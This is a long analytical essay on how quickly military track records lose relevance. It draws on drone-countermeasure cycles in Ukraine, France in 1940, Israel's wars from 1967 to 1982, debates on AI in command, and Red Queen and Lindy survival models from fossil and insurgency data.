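By October the results had improved. UNN's *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) cites an Air Force report of one good night, and Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) cites another of a similar day in early November. The General Staff's weekly total, in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, is better evidence because a single day's result can be luck.

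| Period in 2026 | Jets launched | Shot down or suppressed | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | about 2,800 | 1,460 | 52% | UNITED24 Media, Interfax-Ukraine |
| Night of 13 October | 74 | 58 | 78% | UNN |
| Daytime, 3 November | 74 | 56 | 76% | Defence24 |
| 22–28 November | 1,126 | 871 | 77% | UA.News |

The share of jet-powered drones that got past Ukraine's defences fell from 48 per cent in August to 23 per cent in late November, halving in about three months. Only 9 per cent of the older drones and decoys got through that week. But Russia made up for most of the jets' lost effectiveness by launching more of them, about 160 a day in late November against 90 in August. The number of jets getting through therefore fell only from about 43 a day to 36.

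It is unclear what raised the interception rate. Defence24 thinks it was probably a reorganisation of the interceptor drones. In The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*, the General Staff credits fighter aircraft with a significant role and gives no rate for the faster Geran-5. In mid-October the head of the government's defence innovation agency said that seven types of Ukrainian interceptor had brought down jet-powered drones. According to The Kyiv Independent, the government had ordered just over 1,000 of the new interceptors, while Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia was building around 3,000 jet-powered drones a month. If scarce fighter aircraft produced much of the improvement, it could fade as the attacks grow.

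The response lag also depends on the starting point. Ukraine reached the October results at least nine months after the first jets in 2025, but about three months after the jump in July.

### The fog attacks at Pokrovsk

By late 2025 Russian troops were attacking mostly on foot, because small explosive drones made it too dangerous to bring armoured vehicles near the front. David Axe, a journalist writing for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, describes how they brought the vehicles back under cover of fog, which the daylight cameras on most Ukrainian drones could not see through. The method worked for a few weeks from October, and in early November a mechanised force broke through Ukrainian lines around Pokrovsk, a fortress city in the Donetsk region. Ukraine then switched a large share of its drones to thermal cameras, which detect heat and, according to Axe, can see through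 fog.

This puts the response lag at one or two months. Thermal cameras already existed, and Ukraine uses millions of small drones a year, so it could fit the cameras to replacement drones it needed anyway. Catching the jets, however, required a faster aircraft.

Axe's evidence that the cameras worked is the fall in Russian territorial gains. Citing the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, he reports that the seven-day average peaked on 1 and 2 December at about 27 square miles a day and fell to four by the end of the year, a drop of 85 per cent. He may have meant square kilometres. The institute's average for 2025 was 13.2 square kilometres a day, which makes a peak of 27 square kilometres more plausible than one of 27 square miles (70 square kilometres). The percentage drop is the same in either unit.

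The timing only loosely supports his explanation. Russian gains kept rising for about four weeks after the breakthrough at Pokrovsk, and other things changed that winter, including a Ukrainian campaign to kill Russia's best drone operators. Comparing foggy and clear days would be a better test, but CEPA does not do this. If the cameras made the difference, Russian attacks should have started failing mainly in fog.

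### What the estimates of cycle length measure

Estimates of the length of the countermeasure cycle vary widely, partly because they measure different things. CEPA reports that Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American think tank CNA, concluded in the summer of 2025 that both sides were developing new drones and new defences every two weeks to three months. The Ukrainian researchers who examine wreckage estimated in October 2026 that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, and that Russia can introduce further modifications after two or three months. An electronic warfare officer near Kyiv told The Kyiv Independent that the "fashion" in drone communications changes every three to six months.

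| Estimate from | Event at the start | Event at the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bendett | New drone or defence | Next new drone or defence, on either side | 2 weeks to 3 months |
| Ukrainian researchers | Russian modification | Effective Ukrainian countermeasure | 4 to 6 months |
| Ukrainian researchers | Russian modification | Further Russian modification | 2 to 3 months |
| Electronic warfare officer | Change in drone communications | Next change | 3 to 6 months |
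| Patt | Radio enters use | Radio needs reprogramming or replacement | about 3 months |
| Patt | New weapon at its peak | First countermeasures emerge | about 2 weeks |

The shortest times run only until something new appears, which can happen long before it works well or many units have it. So Patt's two weeks could be accurate even for a weapon that remains useful for months afterwards. The researchers' four to six months run until a countermeasure works, but not necessarily until most units have it, so the full response lag would be longer.

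The speed of adaptation also depends on what has to change. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent quoted by CEPA, says the cycle usually takes a few months, but the two sides can sometimes shorten it to a few weeks, for instance by experimenting with radio frequencies. Patt testified that Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieved about 50 per cent efficiency with their drones, while those that depended on companies and longer supply chains struggled to reach 20 per cent. New hardware takes much longer. The researchers estimate four to six months, little better than the six months the Germans took to answer metre-wave radar with Metox.

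The researchers' figures together imply that Russia can change its drones before Ukraine has countered the previous version. In the simple model of L and M, changing them this quickly would preserve a method's full effect if each change defeated the existing countermeasure. Most of Russia's changes evidently did not, since Ukraine was still shooting down about 95 per cent of the older drones in the spring of 2026. A better-mounted camera and a jet engine both count as modifications, but only the jet engine made most of Ukraine's interceptors too slow. An analyst who counted every change, rather than only those that defeated a defence, would overestimate how quickly that defence's record goes stale.

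Ukraine also has to keep its old countermeasures as it adds new ones, because Russia can return to an older signal at any time. In late November 2026, about 40 per cent of the drones Russia launched were older models or decoys, so Ukraine's long record against them was still useful for part of each attack.

### Campaign methods and the positional war

Methods for running a whole campaign have lasted longer than most of these devices. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) describes one such method on each side. Its authors favour more Western support for Ukraine and rely heavily on Ukrainian data, though they also use geolocated video and posts by Russian military bloggers.

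In early 2025, an elite Russian drone unit called Rubikon developed a technique for starving Ukrainian front-line units by hitting their supply routes with drones. By the middle of the year, Russian commanders had a partly effective model for a whole campaign based on it. The model helped them take Pokrovsk after 22 months of effort. It began to lose its effect in late 2025, so it worked well for between six months and a year.

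Ukraine caused some of that decline by hunting Rubikon's operators, which it had begun doing by August 2025. The rest seems to have come from Rubikon's own success, which led Russia to expand the unit quickly. The Institute for the Study of War thinks this expansion probably lowered the quality of recruits and training. Rubikon's early results came from a small group of specialists, so they became a poorer guide to how the larger unit would perform.

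In 2026 Ukraine used the same idea against Russia. After months of attacks on Russian radars and air defence missiles, it began in the spring to hit fuel trucks, trains and other supply vehicles far behind the front, some more than 160 kilometres away. Many of the strikes used the Hornet, a cheap American-made drone with a range of about 150 kilometres. Russia's advance slowed from 9.8 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2025 to 2.9 in the same months of 2026. These figures exclude areas that small groups of infantry had only infiltrated. The long-range attacks on roads intensified only in May, so they cannot explain much of the slowdown. The Institute for the Study of War gives several causes, including better planning and Ukraine's recovery of a numerical advantage in drones.

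On 1 February 2026 a private company, SpaceX, cut off Russian forces in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. This disrupted Russian command and forced drone crews to use antennas that were easier to find. The Institute for the Study of War calls the cutoff a strong catalyst but not the main cause of Ukraine's gains, since the counterattacks had begun by 29 January. Still, Russian commanders got their January results with a communications system that they no longer had in February.

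By late May Russia was coping with the strikes but had not found a countermeasure. The occupation authorities restricted civilian lorries on a main road to Crimea, and Russian bloggers complained that jamming did not work against the Hornet. They called for more radars, interceptor drones and mobile teams, and for a shared picture of the battlefield. One blogger thought Russia was unlikely to adapt within six to twelve months, which would let Ukraine keep its advantage until at least November 2026 and perhaps until May 2027. The Institute for the Study of War also expected Russia to find an answer eventually.

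None of these methods had ended the positional war that began in late 2023, in which the front moved slowly and neither army could break through and keep advancing. Drones watched and struck almost everything near the front, in a zone that was 15 to 25 kilometres deep by May 2026, so neither side could gather enough troops and vehicles for a major breakthrough. The Institute for the Study of War rejects the common description of this as a stalemate because the two sides are still competing hard and the advantage moves between them.

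The roughly 30 months from late 2023 to May 2026 were long enough for ten three-month cycles or about 65 two-week cycles, on Bendett's estimate. The positional war could outlast so many devices because it did not depend on any one of them. If jamming defeated one kind of drone, another kind could still find and hit whatever moved.

Parts of an officer's experience from 2023 could therefore go out of date at very different speeds. Knowing which radio frequency the Russians were not jamming might have been useful for a few months, while knowing that it was dangerous to gather tanks near the front stayed useful for more than two years. The long deadlock also makes commanders harder to judge. A failed offensive in this period is weak evidence against the general who ordered it, because neither side achieved a major breakthrough.

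The lasting lesson, to keep armour away from the front, may also be going out of date. In March 2026 Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions after Ukrainian forces had suppressed the Russian drones in that sector. The Institute for the Study of War considers that bringing such vehicles so close to the Russian drone zone was impossible in 2025. These were local attacks, and in May neither army could yet carry out a large one. An officer who had correctly learned the lesson would have needed to notice that it no longer held in some places, for a few hours or days.

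## Technological change and fighting the last war

Even an invention with no military purpose can make General Maren's raids less useful. Suppose a civilian railway company develops ready-made track panels for repairing flood damage, and they cut a repair from seven days to one. Maren used to need four or five raids to keep a line closed for a month, and she would now need about thirty.

Here technology has made an old option more expensive. It can also make an option cheaper, remove one or add one that the old record doesn't cover. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, finds all of these changes in Ukraine in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*. From the 1990s, Western armies relied on small numbers of expensive precision weapons. Simpler components and open-source software have since made precision weapons affordable in large numbers, and Ukraine reportedly made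 4 million drones in 2025. When nineteen Russian drones entered Polish airspace that September, dealing with them cost far more than the drones did. An air force could have a perfect record against such small incursions and still be unable to afford the same defence against hundreds of drones at a time.

Armies used to need aircraft or long-range missiles to hit supply depots well behind the front. Drones that reach 30 to 300 kilometres past the front can now hit those depots even when their side doesn't control the air. Fighters that control the upper sky can also no longer keep low-flying drones away from the troops below. A commander who won all her battles while her side controlled the air has therefore lost an advantage that helped her win, even if she still has the same air force.

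Other inventions leave much of a strategist's track record relevant. Zagorodnyuk gives the example of the railway and the telegraph, which transformed supply and command in the nineteenth century but hardly changed the basic logic of battlefield doctrine.

### Why armies notice late

According to an old saying of uncertain origin, generals always prepare to fight the last war. People usually explain this by saying that the last war is recent and vivid, but the evidence that vivid events are more persuasive is weak. Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, notes that a number of psychological studies failed to find this effect, though one found that people believe in it. Some studies found that people's behaviour depends more on events they lived through than on events they heard about.

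An army can also preserve a lesson long after memories have faded. It writes the lesson into its doctrine, the methods by which it trains and plans, and buys matching equipment that it may keep for decades. It promotes the officers who did well, and they later decide which younger officers to promote. Twenty years later, anyone who doubts the method has to persuade people who built their careers on it, and in peacetime there are no battles to show who is right. The army's skill in the old method can also delay its adoption of a better one, a problem known as the competency trap.

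Armies could learn from other countries' wars instead of waiting for their own. The Australian Army Research Centre finds that governments are reassessing their doctrine because of the war in Ukraine, but their learning is fragmented and has not kept pace with events.

### Small states after the world wars

Reiter tested how far states learn from their last big war by studying how small powers in the twentieth century chose between neutrality and an alliance with a great power. His theory predicts that a state will keep a policy that worked in the last world war and drop one that failed. He counted neutrality as a failure if another country invaded. For alliances, he compared the population a state lost with what it gained in the peace settlement, which he admits is a crude measure. He also assumed that the lessons of the latest world war override those of all earlier ones.

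Experience in the previous world war was a very powerful predictor of a small power's later choice. The level of threat had only marginal effects, possibly in the opposite direction to that predicted by balance-of-threat theory, which holds that states ally against whoever threatens them most. The other variables in the model together improved its fit, but only just enough to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

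*Crucible of Beliefs* (Reiter, 1996) concludes that leaders try to repeat past successes and avoid past mistakes. Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway were neutral when Germany invaded them in 1940, and they joined NATO after the war. Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland were also neutral but escaped invasion, and they stayed out of the alliance.

This shows which evidence leaders used, but not that they used it badly. Joining NATO may have been the right choice for Norway, whatever its reasons. Some decisions also don't fit the pattern. Belgium allied with France in 1920 and ended the alliance in 1936, mainly for domestic political reasons. Reiter counts this as a failure for his theory. Sweden gave up neutrality in 2024, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, even though neutrality had long worked for Sweden.

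### France in 1940

After Belgium returned to neutrality, French troops could no longer enter the country to prepare defences before a war began. Farther south, France had strong defences in the Maginot Line, a chain of forts it had built along its German border. The line largely did its job, although it is the most famous example of preparing for the last war. It was meant to protect the border region and push any German attack towards Belgium, and in May 1940 the main German attack did go around it. German troops captured several of the smaller forts before the armistice in June, but none of the large ones.

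The doctrine of methodical battle aged much worse. Late in the First World War, French attacks had succeeded when senior commanders controlled them tightly. The infantry advanced a short distance behind a prepared artillery barrage, then waited while the guns moved up. This saved lives and suited conscripts with little training, so the army kept it. Officers also came to assume that an attacker would need days to bring up enough guns and shells to cross a defended river.

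By 1940 aircraft could do much of the work of artillery, and radios let German tank commanders change their plans on the move. France had plenty of good tanks, but many had no radio. On 13 May German infantry crossed the river Meuse at Sedan after hours of bombing, before most of the German artillery had arrived. The French counterattack began only the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing too.

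The advance into Belgium was a separate mistake. In 1914 the Germans had come through Belgium and occupied much of France's northern industry, so the French wanted to meet them farther forward. When Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, many of the best French and British units hurried into Belgium. The French commander-in-chief, Maurice Gamelin, also sent the Seventh Army, which could have served as his reserve, towards the Netherlands. Seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions were coming through the Ardennes, the wooded hills to the south. They reached the Channel on 20 May and cut off the armies in Belgium.

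The French reasonably expected the main attack in Belgium, since Germany had planned it there until early 1940. But they had more recent evidence than the campaign of 1914. In a 1938 map exercise, General Gaston Prétélat estimated that German forces could get through the Ardennes to the Meuse in about 60 hours. French planners still assumed the advance would take much longer, but in 1940 the Germans took about as long as he had estimated.

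"Fighting the last war" therefore describes the French doctrine better than it does the forts. It only partly explains the loss of the reserve, because a commander who expected another 1914 could still have held an army back in case he was wrong.

### Israel in 1967, 1973 and 1982

France fell too quickly for anyone to learn whether its army could have recovered. But Israel's air force and armoured corps fought three wars in fifteen years, so their record includes both a failure and a recovery.

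In a surprise attack on 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Over the six-day war, Israel lost about 46 aircraft and its opponents lost about 450. Israeli tanks advanced through the Sinai with air support, and Egypt lost roughly 700 tanks there. Afterwards Israel invested heavily in aircraft and tanks, and its armoured units came to rely on them with little infantry or artillery.

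The 1967 victory was good evidence that Israel could destroy parked aircraft in a surprise attack, but much weaker evidence that it could overcome modern air defences, because Egypt's missiles had played little part. Egypt and Syria then built concrete shelters for their aircraft and acquired more Soviet missiles, including anti-aircraft missiles and anti-tank missiles that a soldier could guide. The Soviet Union had developed these weapons with NATO in mind, but Egypt built its war plan around them because of its defeat. Israel had some warning in the summer of 1970, when missiles near the Suez Canal shot down several of its new Phantom fighters.

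On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria struck first. The Israeli division in Sinai sent its tanks forward with little infantry and lost about two-thirds of its roughly 290 tanks within about a day. On 7 October Israeli aircraft attacked Syrian missile batteries using outdated information about their positions, destroying one battery and losing six Phantoms. Over the whole war Israel lost about 100 aircraft, around a quarter of its combat force. Estimates of its tank losses range from about 400 to more than 800, largely because crews repaired many damaged tanks.

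Israel began to recover before the war ended. On 14 October Egypt lost more than 200 tanks when it sent them beyond the cover of its missiles. Israeli ground forces then crossed the canal and overran missile batteries, which let their aircraft operate there again. After the war, Israel put more infantry and artillery back alongside its tanks.

On 9 June 1982 the Israeli air force again attacked Syrian missile batteries, this time in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley. Drones located the batteries and acted as decoys, so the Syrians switched on their radars. Israel then jammed the radars or hit them with missiles that home in on radar signals. It destroyed 17 of the 19 batteries that day without losing an aircraft. In several days of air combat, Israeli fighters shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft and lost none.

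A forecast of Israel's prospects based on 1967 would have been much too optimistic in 1973, and one based on 1973 would have been much too pessimistic in 1982. Syria seems to have relied too heavily on its earlier success, since it left many of its missile batteries in positions Israel already knew. Israel took twelve years from its first losses to the missiles in 1970 to develop a full answer, though its ground attack in 1973 provided a partial one.

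Israel's tanks recovered less completely. By most estimates Israel lost several dozen in 1982 and Syria around 300, but Israeli columns moved slowly along Lebanon's mountain roads. At Sultan Yacoub a tank battalion drove into Syrian positions, had to fight its way out and left several tanks behind. The success in the Bekaa did not settle the war, and Israeli troops remained in Lebanon until 2000.

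### Studying the last war too little

Some historians think the saying that generals fight the last war gets the problem backwards. Williamson Murray argued that armies often fail because they neglect the last war, or study it only to confirm what they already believe. His best evidence is the German army after 1918. James Corum's *The Roots of Blitzkrieg* (1992) describes that army's review of the war.

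In December 1919 General Hans von Seeckt set up more than fifty committees, and over 400 officers eventually took part. He asked them which new situations the war had produced and how well pre-war ideas had dealt with those situations. He also asked for guidelines for the new weapons and a list of unsolved problems. Within a few years the German army had a new manual, which emphasised movement, cooperation between different arms and initiative by junior officers. The British army did not appoint a comparable committee until 1932.

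The German example is strong evidence that an army can study the last war without becoming tied to that war's methods. It is weaker evidence that study alone made the difference, because France also studied the war closely. Germany had lost, and the peace treaty banned it from having tanks and cut its army to 100,000 men, so it had fewer successful methods to defend and less old equipment to keep using. Seeckt's question about unsolved problems may have mattered more than the number of officers involved, since an army that studies only its successes tends to recommend them again.

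The committees also concentrated on how to fight battles. They paid much less attention to how Germany had come to fight so many powerful enemies at once, and by the end of 1941 it was doing so again.

### Does skill outlast new weapons?

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that the most important military skills have changed little since the First World War. Armies survive modern firepower by using cover, spreading out and combining infantry, artillery, tanks and other arms so that some suppress the enemy while others move. At a larger scale, they defend in depth and keep reserves. On this view, better weapons do the most damage to armies that lack these skills.

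Suppose an old weapon kills 20 per cent of the soldiers exposed to it, and a new one kills 60 per cent. An army that exposes a tenth of its soldiers loses 2 per cent of them to the old weapon and 6 per cent to the new one. An army that exposes four-fifths loses 16 per cent to the old weapon and 48 per cent to the new one. Against the new weapon, the first army can go on fighting, while the second collapses. A record of skill at limiting exposure would therefore keep much of its value when weapons change.

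The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* reports Biddle's list of six revolutions that people announced too early: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. The list is a good reason to distrust early announcements, but several of these inventions did eventually change war greatly. Zagorodnyuk counts nuclear weapons among the profound changes, so part of the dispute is about what to call a revolution. He reserves the term for cases in which new technology makes major doctrines unreliable and armies that keep using them cannot compete.

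He thinks Ukraine meets that test, though he accepts that only later generations can be certain. He reports that drone units make up 20 per cent of the force's personnel and cause over 80 per cent of enemy casualties. Davis (2025) similarly argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that cheap drones challenge the old principle of concentrating forces. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, considers the traditional model of combined-arms manoeuvre incompatible with the fighting now emerging.

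Salinas and LeVay (2026) disagree in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, although in 2025 they had described drones as the forefront of a revolution. They compare drones to medieval cavalry, which they argue became dominant because the Roman institutions that trained and paid good infantry had collapsed. Older histories credited the stirrup, but disciplined Swiss infantry later beat mounted knights with formations much like those of ancient Macedon. Salinas and LeVay think drones have flourished in Ukraine because Russia could not coordinate tanks, infantry and aircraft, which left its troops in fixed positions. They argue that an army that could keep moving would drive drone operators from their hiding places and attack their control stations.

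This argument needs a test it could fail, because otherwise anyone could call an army incompetent simply for losing to drones. Drones have also stopped Ukrainian advances, so the weakness of one army cannot be the whole explanation. Salinas and LeVay usefully suggest looking for a battle between large moving forces with drones before either side has dug in, but they had not seen one by February 2026. They also admit that Western analysts, including themselves, may have judged Russia too much by its skill at manoeuvre.

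Other writers take positions in between. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, accepts that there has been a tactical revolution but doubts that aerial drones will dominate for long, because defences are developing quickly. An article in the US Army War College's War Room treats small drones as one more step in the information revolution and denies that they have changed strategic outcomes. An analyst interviewed in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* credits Ukraine's better results partly to drones, but more to their integration with infantry and artillery.

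In terms of the worked example, the two sides of the debate disagree about the share of soldiers exposed. If constant observation raises the careful army's exposure from a tenth to a half, the new weapon kills 30 per cent of its soldiers instead of 6, and the army loses much of its advantage. The small Ukrainian armoured attacks of March 2026 suggest that an army can temporarily reduce its exposure again by suppressing the drones first. This supports Biddle's argument, because suppression is an old skill applied here to a new target. But commanders who had suppressed only guns and trenches would not have had the right track record for such attacks.

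### AI systems that learn from past wars

*Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* retells an apocryphal story about planners who fed a computer data on the Vietnam War and asked when they would win. After a weekend, the computer produced a card that read, "You won in 1965." The story is a joke about induction, or drawing general conclusions from particular cases.

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, explain more precisely where such a system is likely to fail. They divide decisions into prediction, which fills in missing information from existing data, and judgement, which decides how much each outcome matters. Machines do best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in supply and administration. Intelligence and planning often have plenty of data but require hard judgements, so people and machines should work together. Goldfarb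 and Lindsay give people the advantage in strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgements are hard.

They add that it takes human judgement to notice when old data have lost their relevance. The French and Israeli cases show how unreliable that judgement can be. After seeing repeated Egyptian exercises and false alarms along the canal, Israeli analysts in 1973 made the inductive mistake themselves and took the preparations for the October attack as another exercise.

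Developers cannot easily fix the lack of good data on war. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) applies to war eight conditions that favour machine learning, drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. One is a large set of past situations paired with the right answers, but there are few wars on record, and they differ from one another. Another is clear feedback, but the goals of a war are often ambiguous and change as it goes on. A third is that the pattern a system learns stays fairly stable. Lindsay points out that if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, it will ironically weaken this condition for its own success.

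He also revives a warning from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on software for President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys that the enemy could change on the day of battle. Soldiers and programmers normally fix software errors in the field, and during the Vietnam War they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A missile attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. Parnas's argument applies less strongly to most of a strategist's work, because a campaign that lasts months leaves time to correct mistakes.

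In 2020, an AI program beat a human F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, use this example to discuss whether skill transfers to different threats. They doubted that the win proved much, because the program had become so used to complex threats that a simpler one fooled it. This account of their objection comes from Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, who make a more sweeping case against AI in command.

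Hunter and Bowen argue that command depends on abduction, which means finding the best explanation for incomplete and perhaps unfamiliar facts, while machine learning relies on induction. Suppose an enemy's radios go quiet. A system trained on data in which radio silence came before ten retreats will predict another retreat. A good commander might suspect that the enemy has switched to couriers to hide an attack, even if no army in the data ever did so. Hunter and Bowen conclude that more data and computing power cannot give machine learning this ability, in tactics or in strategy.

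The distinction is helpful, but "never" is much stronger than the evidence supports. Current language models can list several explanations for a silent radio network, including couriers, and a commander would care more about the quality of the list than the kind of logic that produced it. The best tool in the US Air Force's planning experiments also produced viable plans far more often than people did. Neither result shows that such a system would recognise a new kind of war, which is the ability that matters here and the hardest to test.

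Later writers disagree about what to do in the meantime. SCSP's *AI for Strategic Warning* (2025) still lists scarce and inconsistent data as one of the two main obstacles to predicting geopolitical events, whose triggers can be random. A War on the Rocks commentary argues that advanced AI should nevertheless shape American command decisions at the operational and strategic levels, even though people may be unable to understand its most decisive recommendations. Commanders who cannot follow a system's reasoning have to rely more on its track record. When a change in technology made that record unreliable, they would have no reasoning to check against the new conditions.

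The training material can also contain an army's mistaken beliefs. In *The Knowledge Trap*, Compound Security Unlocked asks what idea of strategy AI systems absorb from military education, wargames and other training data. French staff papers of the 1930s explained methodical battle clearly and supported it with real victories. A system trained on them would have had no career to protect, so in principle it could have given more weight to Prétélat's exercise than his superiors did. But if it judged ideas by how often they appeared, it would have given one map exercise very little weight against twenty years of doctrine.

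## Red Queen competition and the value of old victories

The French army kept methodical battle for twenty years partly because it had worked in 1918. How far a long run of success justifies trust in a method or a general depends on whether the risk of failure falls as the run continues. There have been too few wars to settle that, but the fossil record covers thousands of lineages that competed for millions of years before dying out.

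### Extinction at a constant rate

In *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973), the American biologist Leigh Van Valen studied how long species, genera and families had lasted. His data covered 25,000 such groups, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. He plotted the share that survived to each age on a logarithmic scale, and most of the curves were close to straight lines. A straight line on such a plot means that survivors of every age die out at the same rate. A genus that has lasted 50 million years is as likely to disappear in the next million as one that has lasted five million. This was surprising because young groups usually occupy a smaller area, which should put them at greater risk, according to Occam's Typewriter's *The Original Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (2010).

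Let λ be the hazard, the rate at which lineages that still exist die out. If λ never changes, the share that reaches age x is e^(−λx). The chance that a lineage of age x lasts for a further time t is then

e^(−λ(x + t)) / e^(−λx) = e^(−λt),

and the age x has dropped out. With a hazard of 0.1 per million years, the chance of lasting another five million years is 61 per cent at any age. The expected remaining life is 1/λ, or ten million years, also at any age. Someone who already knows λ therefore learns nothing from the fact that a lineage is old.

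Van Valen explained the constant rate with a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. A species keeps adapting but never becomes safer, because its predators, prey and competitors adapt too. The term "Red Queen dynamics" now refers to any competition in which each side must keep improving to hold its position against rivals that also improve.

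Suppose General Maren and her neighbour both improve every year, and she keeps winning 60 per cent of their battles. Because her results are steady, it is easy to miss that the methods she used ten years ago might now win only 20 per cent. Her old victories are good evidence that she can keep up with this neighbour, but they don't show that the methods she used then would still work.

The constant rate does not prove Van Valen's explanation. Radioactive atoms also decay at a constant rate without competing. Disasters that strike at random would produce the same straight line.

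### When age is a good sign

In the Lindy pattern, the hazard falls with age, so whatever has lasted a long time will probably last a good while longer. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signals from alien technology might persist, gives the strict version, where the expected remaining life is a fixed multiple k of the current age. The share that survives to age x is then proportional to x^(−(1 + k)/k), and the hazard at age x is (1 + k)/(kx). If k is 1, a method that has lasted ten years will last another ten on average, and its chance of lasting at least another five is (10/15)², or 44 per cent.

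| Age of the method | Chance of five more years, constant hazard of 0.1 a year | Chance of five more years, Lindy pattern with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 61% | 8% |
| 10 years | 61% | 44% |
| 30 years | 61% | 73% |

The average hazard in a group can fall over time even if none of its members improve. Suppose half the lineages in a group have a hazard of 0.10 per million years and the other half 0.25, so that the average is 0.175. The higher-hazard lineages mostly die out first. After 12 million years, 86 per cent of the survivors belong to the lower-hazard half and the average hazard is about 0.12, although no lineage has changed.

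Such a mixture is hard to detect. Van Valen (1979) simulated mixed groups in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* and found that, when the two kinds are equally common, a less than roughly threefold difference in hazard barely shows in the combined curve. Age may therefore carry some information even though his lines are nearly straight. In the same way, Maren's first five victories made it more likely that she was a strong commander without making her any stronger.

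Later fossil studies disagree about the direction of the effect as well as its size. In marine fossils, older genera are more likely than younger ones to survive extinction events. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026), in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*, model this with one adjustable parameter, assuming that no lineage changes over time, and conclude that the early loss of fragile genera accounts for the pattern. A similar dispute concerns graptoloids, an extinct group of floating animals whose young species died out faster than older ones. Evan Johnson (2025), in *Curve-fitting alone cannot validate neutral theory*, lists several explanations that fit Van Valen's Red Queen, including that young species live in small areas.

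If the same holds for generals, a long record would help an army find its good commanders, but fighting more wars would not make a mediocre commander good.

Fossil insects show the opposite effect of age, and only in a crisis. *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* estimates a number that is 1 when extinction risk is constant and higher when it rises with age. During the mass extinction about 252 million years ago, the estimate was 9.2, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 18.7, so old lineages were at much greater risk. In the calmer periods before and after, the estimates were 2.3 and 1.8, and both ranges included 1. The paper counts those periods as support for Van Valen, but the ranges reach 4.7 and 3.2, so they do not exclude a fairly strong effect of age. It speculates that the old lineages had adapted to the world before the crisis. Dinosaurs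 show a similar pattern, but among carnivores and floating single-celled organisms called foraminifera, young groups were more likely to die out. *Origins of Biodiversity*, a review, treats the question as open.

Companies come closer to Van Valen's original result. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms from 1950 to 2009 and found that their risk of disappearing was roughly constant whatever their age. Half of the firms disappeared within about a decade, which implies a risk of about 7 per cent a year. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found a different pattern in knowledge graphs, which are databases that record facts as links between people, places and things. The older a fact was, the less likely a newer one was to replace it. In the best-fitting curve, the risk of replacement rose briefly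 and then fell for most of the range.

Years are a poor measure of a military method's age, because a method can go unused through twenty years of peace without facing any attempt to defeat it. A method that has lasted two years against an enemy working hard on an answer has survived a great many such attempts, and that kind of survival could lend some support to a Lindy argument.

### Fatal attacks in Afghanistan and Iraq

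Survival data record only when something ended. A contest in progress leaves more evidence, because the pace of one side's successes may change. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, measured that pace in individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq. They called a day fatal if insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in the province, and they fitted the gaps between fatal days to the formula

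Tₙ = T₁ · n^(−b).

T₁ is the number of days between the first two fatal days, Tₙ is the length of the nth gap, and b sets how fast the gaps shrink. If the first gap is 100 days and b is 0.5, the fourth gap is 100/√4, or 50 days, and the twenty-fifth is 20 days.

| b | 4th gap, if the first is 100 days | 25th gap | Reading in the Red Queen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 200 days | 500 days | The coalition is gaining |
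| 0 | 100 days | 100 days | The coalition cancels each insurgent advance |
| 0.5 | 50 days | 20 days | The insurgents edge ahead, with setbacks |
| 1 | 25 days | 4 days | The coalition has no effective answer |

Averages go stale quickly under such a curve. If the first gap is 100 days and b is 0.5, the first 25 gaps average about 35 days, but the next one is less than 20. An officer who planned from that average would expect soldiers to die at a little over half the actual rate.

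Johnson and colleagues explain the formula by treating the insurgents' lead over the coalition as a distance that changes with each fatal day. The larger the lead, the sooner the next fatal day comes. If the coalition never responds, the lead grows in proportion to n, which makes b equal to 1. If the coalition counters every advance, the lead and b both stay near zero. In most of the provinces they could fit, b was around 0.5, and in a few it was above 1. In Iraq, b turned negative around the time of the 2007 American troop surge. Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice* reports that the rate of fatal attacks held steady in the Afghan provinces of Kabul and Zabul, which the researchers took as a sign that the coalition was containing the insurgents.

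On this reading, b measures which side is gaining, not which side is ahead, so soldiers could still be dying every week in a province where b is zero.

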